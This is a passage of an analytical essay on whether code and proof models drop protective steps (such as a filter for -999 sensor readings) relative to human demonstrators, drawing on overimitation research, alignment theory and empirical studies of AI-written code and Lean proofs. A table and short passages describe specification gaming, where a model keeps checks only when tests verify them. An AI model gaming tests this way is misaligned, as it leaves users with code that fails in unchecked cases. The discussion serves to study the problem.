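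- **Protective step.** The filter prevents a wrong average when a measurement fails.
- **Provision for future change.** The `missing` parameter allows for a new sensor that marks failures with some other number.

The programmer would probably thank a reviewer for deleting the unused import and the call to `float`, but would object to losing the filter if the readings were raw. The comment and the parameter are harder to judge because their value depends on who will maintain the code and whether anyone will buy another sensor.

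The code doesn't show which reason applies to which part. The call to `float` would be a protective step if the function still had to run under Python 2. The filter would be a habit if the programmer had pasted it from a template into a program whose data were already clean. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in whole projects, where existing code shows what earlier developers chose but rarely why. A chain of `if` statements may date from an old requirement, or a developer may have liked writing it that way.

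Omissions are just as ambiguous. The programmers who wrote the one-line mean may have known the data were clean, forgotten about -999, or not cared.

More demonstrations don't necessarily reveal the demonstrator's goal. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) discusses what Ng and Russell call "degeneracy", where many different goals would make the same observed behaviour the best choice. A programmer who filters might want accurate averages, want to match the rest of the file, or have a manager who insists on input checks. A thousand more filtered functions would fit all of these explanations equally well. Gabriel adds that people's behaviour provides reliable information only about choices they face, so it is a poor guide to rare situations such as emergencies. Demonstrations are therefore least informative about protective steps, which exist for rare situations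 and would be the most dangerous parts to lose.

### What it means to do what someone wants

Gabriel distinguishes several goals that an AI system could be aligned with. The table applies five of them to a case where a user types "average these readings" and supplies a list containing -999.

| Goal | The system does what... | Does the one-line mean satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the user literally asks for | Yes |
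| Expressed intentions | the user means | No, if the user means the average of the measurements |
| Revealed preferences | the user's behaviour shows they prefer | Yes, if the user always writes it that way |
| Informed preferences | the user would want if rational and informed | No, unless a wrong average wouldn't matter to them |
| Interests | is objectively best for the user | Almost certainly not |

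When the readings are clean, the one-line mean satisfies all five goals, except perhaps for a user who expects the data to change later. Gabriel also discusses a sixth goal, values, under which the system does what it morally ought to do.

Gabriel illustrates the obvious weakness of following instructions literally with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Revealed preferences have less obvious weaknesses. People sometimes choose things that harm them, and those who have had few opportunities may learn to want less. A technician who has put up with bad averages for years may have stopped asking for good ones. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't enough, because preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. A programmer who has never come across a -999 has an underspecified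 preference about it, and one who wrongly believes the data are clean has a misinformed one.

Imitation training with cross-entropy is closest to following revealed preferences, since it uses only what the demonstrators wrote and does not remove their biases. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) similarly places methods that infer a goal from behaviour under revealed preferences, and distinguishes them from methods that also try to remove people's cognitive biases, which might recover informed preferences.

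Alignment depends on what the demonstrators would endorse if they were fully informed. A model can therefore do what they would have wanted by departing from what they did, and it can do something they would regret even when it copies them perfectly.

This standard has a limit. Gabriel notes that a person can be rational and fully informed and still want something harmful. A programmer might knowingly accept bad cloud heights because only pilots would suffer from them. Leaving out the filter would then be aligned with the programmer's wishes but not with the pilots' interests.

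### The argument for leaving things out

Somebody who likes the one-line mean could defend it with three premises:

1. The demonstrators wanted a result, and their code was a means to it.
2. The simpler code achieves that result at least as well.
3. The parts it leaves out served no other purpose that the demonstrators would endorse.

If all of this is true, the demonstrators lose nothing they care about, so they should endorse the departure. The argument clearly works for `import math`, but every premise is open to challenge in the case of the filter.

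One objection to the first premise is that people sometimes care about the method as well as the result. A teacher who asks for a proof from first principles doesn't want a citation of the theorem. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* gives the example of clinking glasses before drinking. Skipping the clink would be more efficient but would miss the point of the custom. According to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, theorists of cultural evolution think that copying actions without selecting among them lets children acquire conventions and rituals whose function isn't obvious. Similarly, the maintainers of a software project may want every new function to follow the conventions of the surrounding code.

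The defender can reply that the method is part of the result when the maintainers want matching code. This preserves the first premise but makes the second harder to establish, because passing the tests no longer shows that the simpler code does everything the demonstrators wanted.

The second premise is hard to establish from tests alone, as the *SWE-Proof* audit showed. But the demonstrators' filtered function needs the same scrutiny, because if every measurement fails, the filter leaves an empty list and the function crashes when it divides by zero. A fair comparison means running both versions on the same inputs and considering how often each one fails and how much harm the failures do. This is easy when the data are known to contain no -999. The filter then removes nothing, so the two functions always agree and the second premise is true.

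The third premise faces an objection known as Chesterton's fence. G. K. Chesterton argued that a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road should find out why somebody put it there before removing it. By the same reasoning, failing to see what a filter does is no evidence that it does nothing. Anyone who runs the function only on [10, 12, 14] has had no chance to see the filter's effect.

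### People copy useless steps too

A defender of simpler code can reply that people keep many steps that serve no purpose, so a step's presence is weak evidence that it has a purpose. This has good experimental support. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed 16 children aged three and four how to get a sticker out of a box with a stick. An adult first pushed the stick into a hole in the top, where it only hit a barrier, then opened a door in the front and used the stick to pull out the sticker.

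The children couldn't tell that the first step was useless when the box was opaque, but they could see the barrier when it was clear. Their behavior didn't differ significantly between the two boxes. Children who started with the opaque box made a median of 71% of their insertions into the useless hole with that box and 80% with the clear one. The experimenter had told the children to do whatever they thought necessary and then left the room, so they had little reason to perform for her.

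Psychologists call the copying of useless actions *overimitation*. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* describes it as robust in children and adults and across cultures. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports that adults and children also did it when they didn't know they were in an experiment. If people pass on useless actions this readily, a large collection of human-written code probably contains many useless lines.

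Children don't copy everything. Horner and Whiten discuss an earlier study in which three-year-olds were able to leave out an irrelevant action when the demonstrator said "Oops" after it. They suggest that the children in their own experiment, who saw the whole sequence three times before their first turn, thought the useless step was deliberate. A finished program rarely marks its mistakes, so readers have to guess which lines the programmer would take back.

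So overimitation weakens the objection from Chesterton's fence, but how much depends on the costs. Let $p$ be the probability that an unexplained step matters, $L$ the loss if it matters and somebody removes it, and $c$ the cost of keeping it. Keeping the step is worthwhile if

$$pL > c$$

If the filter adds one minute of reading in total for its maintainers, and a wrong average would take eight hours to track down, keeping the filter saves time in expectation whenever $p$ is above 1 in 480, or about 0.2%. Showing that people often write useless code might lower $p$ from 50% to 10%, which is still far above that threshold. For `import math`, anyone can search the file and confirm that nothing uses it, which brings $p$ close to zero.

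One theory of overimitation, which *Social Learning in the Real-World* calls "copy-all, refine later", is that children first copy every action and then drop the unnecessary ones as they gain experience. This is also a sensible policy for steps that protect against rare cases, if the later experience includes those cases. In reinforcement learning, the model's later experience is limited to what the score measures, so it may never include a rare case such as a -999.

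### Drift as a disposition

Suppose the readings are clean, all three premises are true and the one-line mean is what the programmers would want. The model may have left out the filter because an earlier part of the program had already removed the missing values. Or it may leave the filter out of almost every averaging function it writes. The output is the same in both cases, and we can't use the argument from the premises to tell them apart because it concerns only this function.

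Drift is a disposition, which means a tendency that holds across many tasks. A model drifts with respect to a step if it omits the step more often than its demonstrators did, and

$$P(\text{omit} \mid \text{step matters}) \approx P(\text{omit} \mid \text{step doesn't matter})$$

If the omissions are aligned, the probability on the left is much lower than the one on the right.

For example, suppose that one model omits the filter in 95% of tasks with clean data and 5% of tasks with raw data, while a second model omits it in 95% of both. On clean data, the models write the one-line mean equally often, so a good answer doesn't help an evaluator tell which model wrote it. On raw data, the second model is 19 times as likely to omit the filter, but a bad answer still doesn't prove that the second model wrote it, since the first also makes this mistake in one of every 20 raw tasks.

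If only 5% of the tasks involve raw data, the second model leaves out a necessary filter in just under 5% of all its answers. A casual user could easily conclude that it had good judgement.

Drift can produce a better result than more careful code would have. Suppose the sensor fails for a whole night, so every reading is -999. The function with the filter crashes because it has no readings left to average. The one-line mean returns -999, which the next program correctly treats as a missing average. The programmers would be glad of that output, but they wouldn't endorse the tendency that produced it. Alignment requires that they would still approve once they knew why the model had left out the filter, so this omission is drift.

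Horner and Whiten's twelve young chimpanzees provide a contrast. They saw the same demonstration as the children, with food as the reward. Those that started with the opaque box put a median of 59% of their insertions into the useless hole, but this fell to 6% when they moved to the clear box. They dropped the step only once they could see that it did nothing, which is roughly what Chesterton recommended. The chimpanzees that started with the clear box mostly went on skipping the step with the opaque one, presumably because they had already learned that it was useless. Each group had only six animals, so the percentages are rough, but the drop from the opaque box to the clear one is unlikely to be chance.

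### Learners who make a language more regular

The same preference for simpler solutions can help in one case and do harm in another. In *When learners surpass their models* (2004), Singleton and Newport studied a deaf boy they called Simon. His only source of American Sign Language was his deaf parents, who had learned it after the age of 15 and, like most late learners, used many of its forms inconsistently. At seven, Simon signed much more regularly than they did, and on most of the sign components the researchers tested, he equalled children whose parents were native signers.

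His parents would presumably have welcomed this, since they were trying to use the standard forms themselves. But Simon adopted their most frequent form whether or not it was correct, much as a model does at a low sampling temperature. The result was usually good because his parents usually used the correct form. But Hudson Kam and Newport (2009), in *Getting it right by getting it wrong*, point out that his parents most often used a handshape for vehicles that is not the typical one in the language, and that Simon used it consistently.

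Hudson Kam and Newport saw something similar when they taught an invented language to 30 children, most of them five or six years old. In one version, a small grammatical word accompanied every noun in a sentence, and in the others it was sometimes missing or replaced by rarer words. By the end, 26 of the children followed a consistent pattern of their own, whichever version they had heard. Twelve always used the main word and ten never used any of these words.

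Of the seven children who heard the word with 60% of the nouns and nothing with the rest, four dropped it completely. But the vocabulary lessons had presented every noun on its own, so the children had heard many more bare nouns than the 60% figure implies. They may not have been choosing shorter sentences over the majority pattern, and it is safer to conclude that they preferred consistency.

Adults behaved differently, and their results are more encouraging for protective steps. In one experiment, adults heard common grammatical words mixed unpredictably with 16 rare ones. They used the common words almost 90% of the time, although these had made up only 60% of what they heard. In another experiment, the rare words were equally rare, but each always went with particular nouns, and adults reproduced them fairly accurately. So adults dropped the rare words when nothing predicted them, not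 just because they were rare.

If language models resemble these adults, a filter that programmers use whenever the data are raw is more likely to survive than one they add haphazardly. The analogy is loose, but the prediction agrees with the simulations by Abreu and colleagues, in which models learned from the experts who tended to write about each subject.

### Omissions that seem to have a reason

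Even when a learner's omissions appear to depend on whether a step was necessary, something else may explain them. In a 2002 experiment, Gergely, Bekkering and Király had 14-month-old infants watch an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. The infants were more likely to copy the action if her hands had been free than if she had been using them to hold a blanket around herself. The researchers concluded that infants judge whether an action was rational. On their account, an adult whose hands were occupied had a reason to use her head that didn't apply to the infants.

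Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment and found the same difference, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were busy. They suspected that the sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket was distracting the infants from what she did with her head, so they added a condition in which she wore the blanket throughout a five-minute play session beforehand. Her hands were just as busy, and the infants had more time to notice this, but 11 of 15 copied the head touch.

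This is strong evidence against the rational explanation, which predicts that copying would stay low. In a second, less decisive test, the adult's hands were free but there were red smiley faces on the table. Eight of 15 infants copied her, which isn't significantly different from either original result.

Other researchers have proposed that copying depends on whether the infant's posture matches the adult's. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, argue that the results behind that proposal have other explanations. A later study, *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, also found no evidence of rational inference.

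A model could look sensible for an irrelevant reason. For example, it might leave out the filter on clean data because tasks with clean data tend to have shorter descriptions, and then also leave it out on raw data whenever the user writes a short request.

### Inability and specification gaming

A model may also omit the filter because it can't write one that works or doesn't recognise -999 as a missing value. Asking for the filter should expose this inability. In *RADAR*, o4-mini performed badly on tables with placeholder values even though it had instructions to watch for them, so a tendency to leave things out is unlikely to explain all of its errors.

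In specification gaming, the omissions depend on what the tests check. The table shows what each explanation predicts in its pure form:

| Explanation | Filter matters and tests check it | Filter matters but tests don't check it | Filter doesn't matter | User asks for the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Keeps it | Keeps it | Omits it | Writes it |
| Drift | Omits it | Omits it | Omits it | Can write it |
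| Inability | Omits it | Omits it | Omits it | Fails |
| Specification gaming | Keeps it | Omits it | Omits it | Depends on the tests |

A real model can show a mixture of these patterns. It may also drift on one kind of step but not another. For example, it might drop comments everywhere but drop input checks only where they are redundant.

### Other meanings of drift

In machine learning, "drift" often means that later training has moved a model's probabilities away from those of an earlier version, called the *reference model*. Researchers usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A small distance doesn't guarantee that protective steps survive. For example, if training raises the probability of `return` in the sensor function from 0.6 to 0.99, the model will almost never write the filter, but the divergence will grow by only about 0.46, using natural logarithms.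 Averaged over 1,000 tokens whose probabilities otherwise stay the same, that is less than 0.0005 per token. A model could also move far from its reference by changing its formatting and still keep every check.

People also use "drift" for the loss of rare content when models train on other models' output. Suppose 1% of a model's programs include some step, and its successor trains on 100 of them. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 includes the step, which leaves the successor no example to copy. The step can be lost this way whether or not it mattered. If we treat the older model as the demonstrator, this is also drift in the sense of a disposition to omit things regardless of their importance.

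### Whether coding agents follow precedent or intent

Zhu and colleagues tested *coding agents*, systems in which a model reads, edits and runs code by itself, on choices where existing code and the user's wishes might conflict. Four agents, based on two Claude models and two GPT models, each added a function to a small web application. The researchers studied six choices, such as whether to return a task's identifier as a number or as text, and hidden tests accepted either option.

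When the application contained no similar functions, the agents chose the same option in 359 of 360 trials. In all six cases, that option was the most direct way to write the required behaviour, without an extra conversion, wrapper or naming convention. This is clear evidence that the agents share a default for plain code. The agents use finished models, so the experiment doesn't show whether imitation or later training produced that default.

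When all six existing functions used the option the agents avoided by default (the less direct one for every choice but one), the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 trials. A model that drifted towards plain code regardless of context wouldn't have done this. The instructions did ask the agents to follow the project's conventions, which makes the result less surprising. But the agents also followed nearby code in four real open-source projects, where they had no guidance about the choice. All 945 working solutions that the researchers could classify there handled errors the same way as the neighbouring functions.

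An agent can follow existing code without understanding why it is there, much as the children kept pushing a stick into a useless hole. The agents adopted a pattern 96% of the time when it appeared in three files that dealt with the same kind of record, but only 4% of the time when the three files dealt with a similar kind. In one case, a single example in the right file led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to adopt the pattern in 11 of 15 trials, while two examples in other files never did. None of these files gave a reason for the pattern, so the agents were responding to where it appeared and not to what it was for.

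Written instructions worked much better than examples. Although all the existing code used a different option, two of the agents wrote working code using the option the researchers wanted in 59 of 60 trials when a written rule named it and gave it priority. They did so in 38 of 60 trials when they saw only a code example, and never without guidance. In the open-source projects, a written rule raised the figure from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120. The agents were therefore able to write the less direct code, so inability doesn't explain why they defaulted to more direct code.

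For the sensor function, this suggests that a programmer who wants the filter should ask for it in words instead of hoping the model will infer it from other functions. But the rules in the experiment named the option to use, whereas a programmer who wrote only that the readings come straight from the sensor would be giving a reason and leaving the agent to work out what followed. Both options were also equally correct, so no choice involved a protective step. The experiment didn't address whether agents would keep an unexplained filter that no test checks.

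## Shorter programs

It is easy to judge what a model leaves out of a program when the user has said they want the shortest one that works and don't care about anything else. It is much harder when the user only described a task and got back a short program.

### Code golf

*Code golf* is a contest to solve a programming problem in the fewest characters or bytes. Padwal (2025), in *CodeGolf Bench*, traces it to Perl programmers in the 1990s. If a model learns from golfers and then beats them, they have no reason to object, since any of them would have submitted the shorter program if they had thought of it.

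The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship set 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle gives a few pairs of small coloured grids. Contestants had to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and write it in Python. Kohei, Jokrasa and THUNDER (2025), in *Parallel Sampling & Rule-based Prompt Generation for Code Golf*, whose team came fourth, give the score for a correct program as

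$$\max(1,\ 2500 - \text{length in bytes})$$

The final ranking added up the scores on all 400 puzzles.

A contestant who saw only a few examples could have stored the right answers instead of computing them. According to *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025), the organisers prevented this by generating hundreds of new examples for each puzzle, 100,000 in all, and requiring a program to get every one right. Storing that many answers would take far more bytes than computing them.

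In the first puzzle, a 3×3 grid becomes a 9×9 grid. Each coloured cell turns into a copy of the whole grid, and each black cell turns into a black block. *Golfing ARC-AGI with a Evolutionary Agentic Loop* (2025), an account by a member of the team that came 19th, gives a 61-byte solution. With the variables renamed, it is:

```python
p=lambda g:[[x&y for x in r for y in s]for r in g for s in g]
```

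Black is 0 and each other colour has its own digit. The `&` compares two numbers bit by bit, so it returns 0 if either cell is black and returns the colour if both cells have the same one. It would fail on a grid with two colours, because `1&2` is 0. But the generator uses only one colour per grid, so the program doesn't need to handle mixed colours. The best public solution was three bytes shorter and relied on the same fact.

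By the same logic, a golfer would include the -999 filter from the sensor example only if one of the tests contained a -999.

The organisers hoped the entries could serve as "canonical reference solutions" for ARC, according to NeurIPS's *The 2025 Google Code Golf Championship*. That seems optimistic, because golfed code is rarely the standard way to write anything. Kohei and colleagues even aimed for the smallest *compressed* size, since Python can unpack and run a compressed program, and this produced strings of bytes that nobody can read.

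### Models against human golfers

Padwal compared models with people on problems from the website code.golf. The championship hadn't done this, because teams could mix generated and hand-written code. Padwal gave nine models from early 2025 ten attempts each at every problem in Python and in C++, prompting them to use as few characters as possible. Each model's shortest working program was then ranked by percentile among the human solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average percentile of 73.9 in C++ and 68.0 in Python. The weakest model in C++, Llama 4 Scout, averaged 16.7. Solutions on the site stay private unless the people who wrote them publish them, so the models were probably not reproducing memorized solutions.

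These averages may be too high. Padwal says that a failed problem counts as zero, so a model would have to solve at least 73.9% of the problems to average 73.9. But the best pass rate Padwal reports for C++ is 66.55% in eight attempts, and two more attempts seem unlikely to make up the difference. Perhaps the averages leave out failed problems. Even then, the best models wrote shorter programs than most golfers on the problems they could solve.

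Kohei and colleagues say that language models typically favour readability and explanation, and struggle to golf without explicit instructions. Their system analysed the structure of the current best program, turned the analysis into specific advice, and prompted a model for four new versions at each of 10 to 30 steps. The 19th-placed team gave its model a list of golfing tricks and a history of earlier solutions. On one puzzle, three successive versions took 168, 134 and 111 bytes, while the best known solution took 99. The 168-byte version still had spaces around its equals signs.

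These are competitors' impressions, not results from a controlled test. Still, if models had a strong built-in preference for short code, getting it would not take this much prompting and searching.

### Functions written from a description

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, studied code that models kept short without being asked to. They took 507,044 Python and Java functions, each with a short description by its programmers, from almost 17,000 open-source projects. Three models then wrote their own versions. GPT-3.5 Turbo received the description, while DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder also received the function's first line, which gives its name and inputs.

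In this table, complexity is the average cyclomatic complexity, and "flagged" is the share of functions in which a security scanner found at least one weakness:

| Author | Python lines | Python complexity | Python flagged | Java lines | Java complexity | Java flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 12.72 | 3.97 | 5.6% | 13.38 | 3.48 | 3.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.89 | 2.47 | 8.0% | 8.42 | 2.35 | 8.2% |
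| DeepSeek-Coder | 5.16 | 2.00 | 8.0% | 6.70 | 1.83 | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 4.47 | 1.84 | 5.7% | 6.14 | 1.90 | 6.1% |

Across both languages, the models' functions averaged 6.75 fewer lines than people's. They also had more high-risk weaknesses, such as ones that let an attacker run commands on the computer.

The types of weakness only partly support the idea that the missing lines were safety checks. Each model wrote thousands of Python functions that read XML files without the usual restrictions, which looks like a missing protective step. In Java, however, the most common weakness was writing sensitive information to log files, and another common one was leaving in debugging code, both of which involve code the models added. The weakness most like a missing -999 filter is a failure to check for unusual conditions. In Python, people had the most cases of it, with 13,157, compared with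 8,214 for Qwen2.5-Coder and far fewer for the other two models. The models' lower counts may be partly because a function that does less has fewer conditions to check.

Unused inputs are better evidence that the models left out something useful. Suppose a model is completing a function that begins `def average(readings, missing=-999):`, and it writes only `return sum(readings) / len(readings)`. The code runs but ignores the value that marks missing data. A code checker gave 213,264 warnings about unused inputs for Qwen2.5-Coder's 285,249 Python functions, and 111,703 for DeepSeek-Coder's. Some of these will be harmless, but programmers usually have a reason for giving a function an input.

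The study has serious limits. Nobody ran the functions, so we don't know how many of the short ones worked. The researchers relied on *static analysers*, which search a program's text for suspicious patterns and can flag safe code or miss real faults. DeepSeek-Coder also returned nothing for 19,612 of the Python functions. Even if the averages count those as zero lines, leaving them out would raise its Python average only from 5.16 to about 5.5 lines.

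All three models are also old and far less capable than current ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote its functions in April 2023), so the rates of weaknesses in their code are a poor guide to what models write now.

The biggest problem is that the programmers knew the rest of the project, while the models were given a description less than a third as long as the code. If the description of an averaging function doesn't mention -999, a model probably won't filter it out. The project still loses the filter, but because of missing information, not necessarily a preference for simple code.

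### Months of changes to a project

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, gave models access to the whole project. Each of their 100 tasks starts from an old version of an open-source Python project, and the goal is to reach a version that came, on average, 233 days and 71 sets of changes later. One agent looks at the tests the current code fails and writes up to five requirements. A second agent changes the code to meet them, and the two repeat this up to 20 times.

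On the tasks they solved, all 20 models tended to change fewer lines than the projects' developers had. All 20 also scored worse than the developers on the maintainability index, although 15 did better on a check of conventions such as line length and naming. Chen and colleagues conclude that the developers' extra lines were "purposeful investments in code quality", such as splitting code into reusable parts.

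Some of them probably were. But the programming agent was instructed to make only necessary changes and not to expand the scope, so reorganising the code would have been disobedient. The changes were shorter at least partly because somebody asked for simplicity.

The agents and developers also had different tasks. The agents only had to make the tests pass, while developers working for months may add features that no test covers. For a single bug report, models usually change *more* lines than developers do. So I expect much of the gap in *SWE-CI* to come from the additional work included in the developers' changes.

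The maintainability index is also a rough proxy. A common version is

$$\text{MI} = 171 - 5.2\ln V - 0.23M - 16.2\ln L$$

where $L$ is the number of lines, $M$ is the cyclomatic complexity, and $V$ grows with the number of operators and names in the code. Doubling the number of lines costs 11.2 points, as much as about 49 extra decisions. Moving half of a file into a second file would therefore raise the average score per file by at least 11 points, even if the logic stayed the same. Deleting the -999 filter from the sensor function would also improve its score.

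There is more direct evidence that the models' changes caused problems. Most models broke at least one previously passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks, and only two Claude Opus models avoided this in more than half. But the instructions also forbade the agents to run any tests, which must have made breakages more likely, and Chen and colleagues give no comparable figure for the developers.

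Researchers could test whether the extra lines were worth writing by asking the same programmers or agents to add new features to both final versions. If the developers' version took less work to extend, that would support the idea that the extra lines made later changes easier.

### Improvements that agents don't choose

*Refactoring* means reorganising code without changing what it does. *CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents choose the same refactorings as developers. It used 100 large refactorings from open-source projects, with an average of 2,605 edited lines in 92 files. One version of each task described the change in about 1,900 characters, while the other only named an area to improve, in 38 characters on average.

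A patch scored zero if it caused a major regression in the project's tests. Otherwise, its score was the share of automatic rules it satisfied. Most of these rules checked that an old pattern was gone, and the rest checked that a new one was present.

GPT-5.2 scored the highest of the five agents both with the detailed description (69.6%) and with only the area to improve (7.9%). The second score rose to 15.1% when GPT-5.2 wrote a plan first, and to 20.6% when it wrote several plans and a judge that knew the developers' refactoring picked the closest one.

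GPT-5.2 could clearly make changes of this size, so inability doesn't explain the 7.9%. But the score measures agreement with one particular choice, and there is often more than one good way to reorganise a program. Nobody gave the 38-character version to other developers, who might have scored badly too.

Patch size is more informative. For three of the agents, patches were about two to three times larger when they planned first. Thillen and colleagues also describe shortcuts, such as adding a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of import statements. These findings give some support to the idea that models stop at a small change even when asked for an improvement, and suggest that users can get a more thorough change by asking for a plan.

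### After the code is in use

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tracked 3.52 million code changes at a large company from April 2025 to April 2026. The company's tools record which code comes from AI as programmers work, so the researchers didn't have to guess which code that was. They made their detailed comparison in C++.

AI wrote slightly shorter functions than people but made larger changes, so whether it wrote less code depends on which you measure. The median function was 11 lines for AI and 15 for people, with the same median complexity. The median change was 89 lines for AI and 33 for people.

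The AI-written functions were shorter than the human ones even though they made fewer calls to the standard library and had about twice as many loops. A table in the paper implies about 60% fewer calls, but the text gives 30% to 40%. The models wrote their own code for work that a shared, often faster routine could have done.

Another omission is only a few characters long. When a C++ program adds a piece of text to a list, it normally makes a copy. If the program no longer needs the original, `std::move` lets the list take it over without copying:

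```cpp
names.push_back(name);              // copies the text
names.push_back(std::move(name));   // avoids the copy
```

Both lines produce the same list, so testing the program's output doesn't show which one it uses. Warnings about missing moves were 39% more common in AI-written code.

The effects of these habits may accumulate. Over the year, computing use grew by about 31% in functions written mostly by AI and 25% in those written mostly by people. Memory use grew by about 36% and 25%, respectively. But the company had to undo AI-written changes at about 0.9 times the rate for human changes, and warnings about correctness and safety were also slightly rarer. The omissions that survived review seem to have reduced efficiency more than they caused failures.

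AI-written changes received 1.39 times as many review comments, and 1.92 times as many that had to be resolved before approval. I put little weight on this, because the median AI change was 2.7 times as long and the ratios don't adjust for length. More generally, programmers may use AI for different kinds of work, and the data combine everything from simple autocomplete to recent agents.

Tran and colleagues suspect that the models didn't use libraries because they lacked context about the company's code. Annie Vella, an engineer quoted in LeadDev's *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026), points out that people also rewrite tools they have never come across, even though they can ask each other. Missing context is a good explanation for not using an internal library, but it doesn't explain leaving out `std::move`, which is part of standard C++.

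In a small experiment, a model rewrote 50 functions. Feedback that named the inefficiencies to avoid reduced the average number of warnings from 1.26 to 1.12 per function. So telling a model what it tends to leave out helps, though only slightly in this case.

### Economies and losses

The golfers shortened their programs by leaving out readable names and code for mixed colours, which had no value under contest rules that counted only correct output and length. The same omissions would be a loss in a project that somebody has to maintain.

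Omitting a useful `std::move` is a small loss, since hardly any programmer would choose a slower program to save 11 characters. Writing a loop instead of calling a faster library routine is usually a loss too, though it can be reasonable if the library is hard to install or maintain. Ignoring an input is probably a loss unless the function never needed it.

Only running the code would show whether the branches missing from Cotroneo and colleagues' functions were needed. The smaller changes in *SWE-CI* saved effort for anyone who only wanted the tests to pass. Whether they hurt the projects' maintainers depends on how hard the next change is, which nobody has measured.

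## Shorter proofs

Formal proofs are the clearest case for judging a preference for simplicity, because a shorter proof can't have lost something that nobody tested, as a shorter program may have.

A *formal proof* uses a language precise enough for a program to check every step. In Lean, the author states a theorem and gives a series of commands called *tactics*. The tactic `linarith`, for instance, looks for a proof by combining equations and inequalities. The tactics build a detailed proof, and a part of Lean called the *kernel* accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and from theorems already proved. If the kernel accepts two proofs of the same statement, both prove it, even if one is a hundred times as long. The kernel would reject a proof that failed to handle a rare case, as the one-line mean fails to handle -999.

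A shorter proof can still be slower to check or harder to learn from, and it may not prove the statement that someone intended.

### Short proofs in a human-run library

OpenAI's GPT-f was an early sign that a model trained largely on people's proofs could find shorter ones. Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, trained it on the main library of Metamath, a formal language whose steps are much smaller than Lean's. They split the library's roughly 38,000 proofs into about three million steps and trained GPT-f to predict each step from the goal that the step proves. Computer-generated proofs made up only about 1% of the training data, although later versions also learned from proofs GPT-f had found itself.

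The researchers then had GPT-f prove theorems already in the library and compared its proofs with the existing ones. They submitted 23 shorter proofs, which were accepted into the library. One Metamath user was impressed that GPT-f had found much shorter proofs even after the community's recent general effort to shorten them. Another pointed out that one of the shorter proofs treated two variables symmetrically and didn't rely on the existence of a class of all sets.

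Polu and Sutskever also checked that the new proofs used no additional axioms. This matters because extra assumptions can make a proof shorter. With the axioms and the statement fixed, the community could see exactly what had changed, and it cared about proof length, so this is a very clear case of alignment.

GPT-f's shorter proofs aren't good evidence that it preferred short proofs. The researchers looked for shorter proofs and don't report how often GPT-f's were longer. The search method also favoured brevity. GPT-f worked backwards from the theorem, and in its basic version the search always turned next to the goal reached by the most probable series of steps. Each further step lowers the total probability of a series, so the search tended to finish short proofs first.

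The 23 proofs were a first only for deep learning. Polu (2020) pointed out to Metamath users in *GPT-f paper* that older kinds of theorem prover had already contributed many proofs to other libraries.

### Why newer provers write long proofs

Later provers wrote longer proofs. ByteDance's Seed-Prover wrote a 4,357-line Lean proof of the first problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It has 16 times as many characters as the same proof in ordinary mathematical language.

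Gu and colleagues, who developed ProofOptimizer to shorten such proofs, attribute the excess length to the reward. Developers train these provers with reinforcement learning that scores only whether a proof is correct, so redundant steps don't lower the score. In one of their examples, the task is to show that a negative whole number $x$ is at most -449 if $24x$ leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 1199. The prover Goedel-Prover-V2 set up a series of intermediate claims and checked every value from -448 to -1. The whole-number arithmetic tactic `omega` proves the result on its own, but the prover didn't find that proof in 64 attempts.

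The explanation is plausible, and it fits how rewards from tests can favour needless fallback code. But Gu and colleagues didn't train a prover with a different reward for comparison, so some of the excess could come from the examples the provers had imitated.

### How ProofOptimizer works

For a statement $s$, the goal is to find

$$p^* = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{x \text{ proves } s} \mathcal{L}(x)$$

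In words, $p^*$ is the proof of $s$ with the lowest score on some simplicity measure $\mathcal{L}$, which here is the number of Lean tokens.

The first component is a *linter*, a program that finds and deletes tactics that change nothing. On proofs that Goedel-Prover-V2 had written for miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems, the linter reduced the average length from 334 tokens to 302. On PutnamBench, which uses problems from a university competition, the average fell from 1,468 to 1,359. Steps that did nothing therefore made up less than a tenth of the text. Most of the later savings come from replacing steps that did some work.

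The second component is a language model with 7 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues had no collection of long proofs paired with short ones, so they used *expert iteration*, in which a model learns from its own best attempts. They started with 145,000 proofs by Goedel-Prover-V2 and repeated three steps:

1. The model proposes four shorter versions of each proof.
2. Lean checks them, and the researchers keep the shortest valid version.
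3. If that version is at least 20% shorter than the original, the pair becomes a training example.

After three rounds, the model was much better at shortening proofs. Each round used imitation training with the usual loss, but the demonstrations were the model's own shortest successful proofs, selected by a filter. The model's brevity comes from that selection, so knowing only that it learned by imitation would not explain it.

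The researchers trained another version with two rounds of expert iteration followed by reinforcement learning. If $|x|$ is the length of the original proof and $|y|$ is the length of the new one, the reward for a valid proof that is no longer than the original is

$$R(x, y) = \frac{|x| - |y|}{|x|}$$

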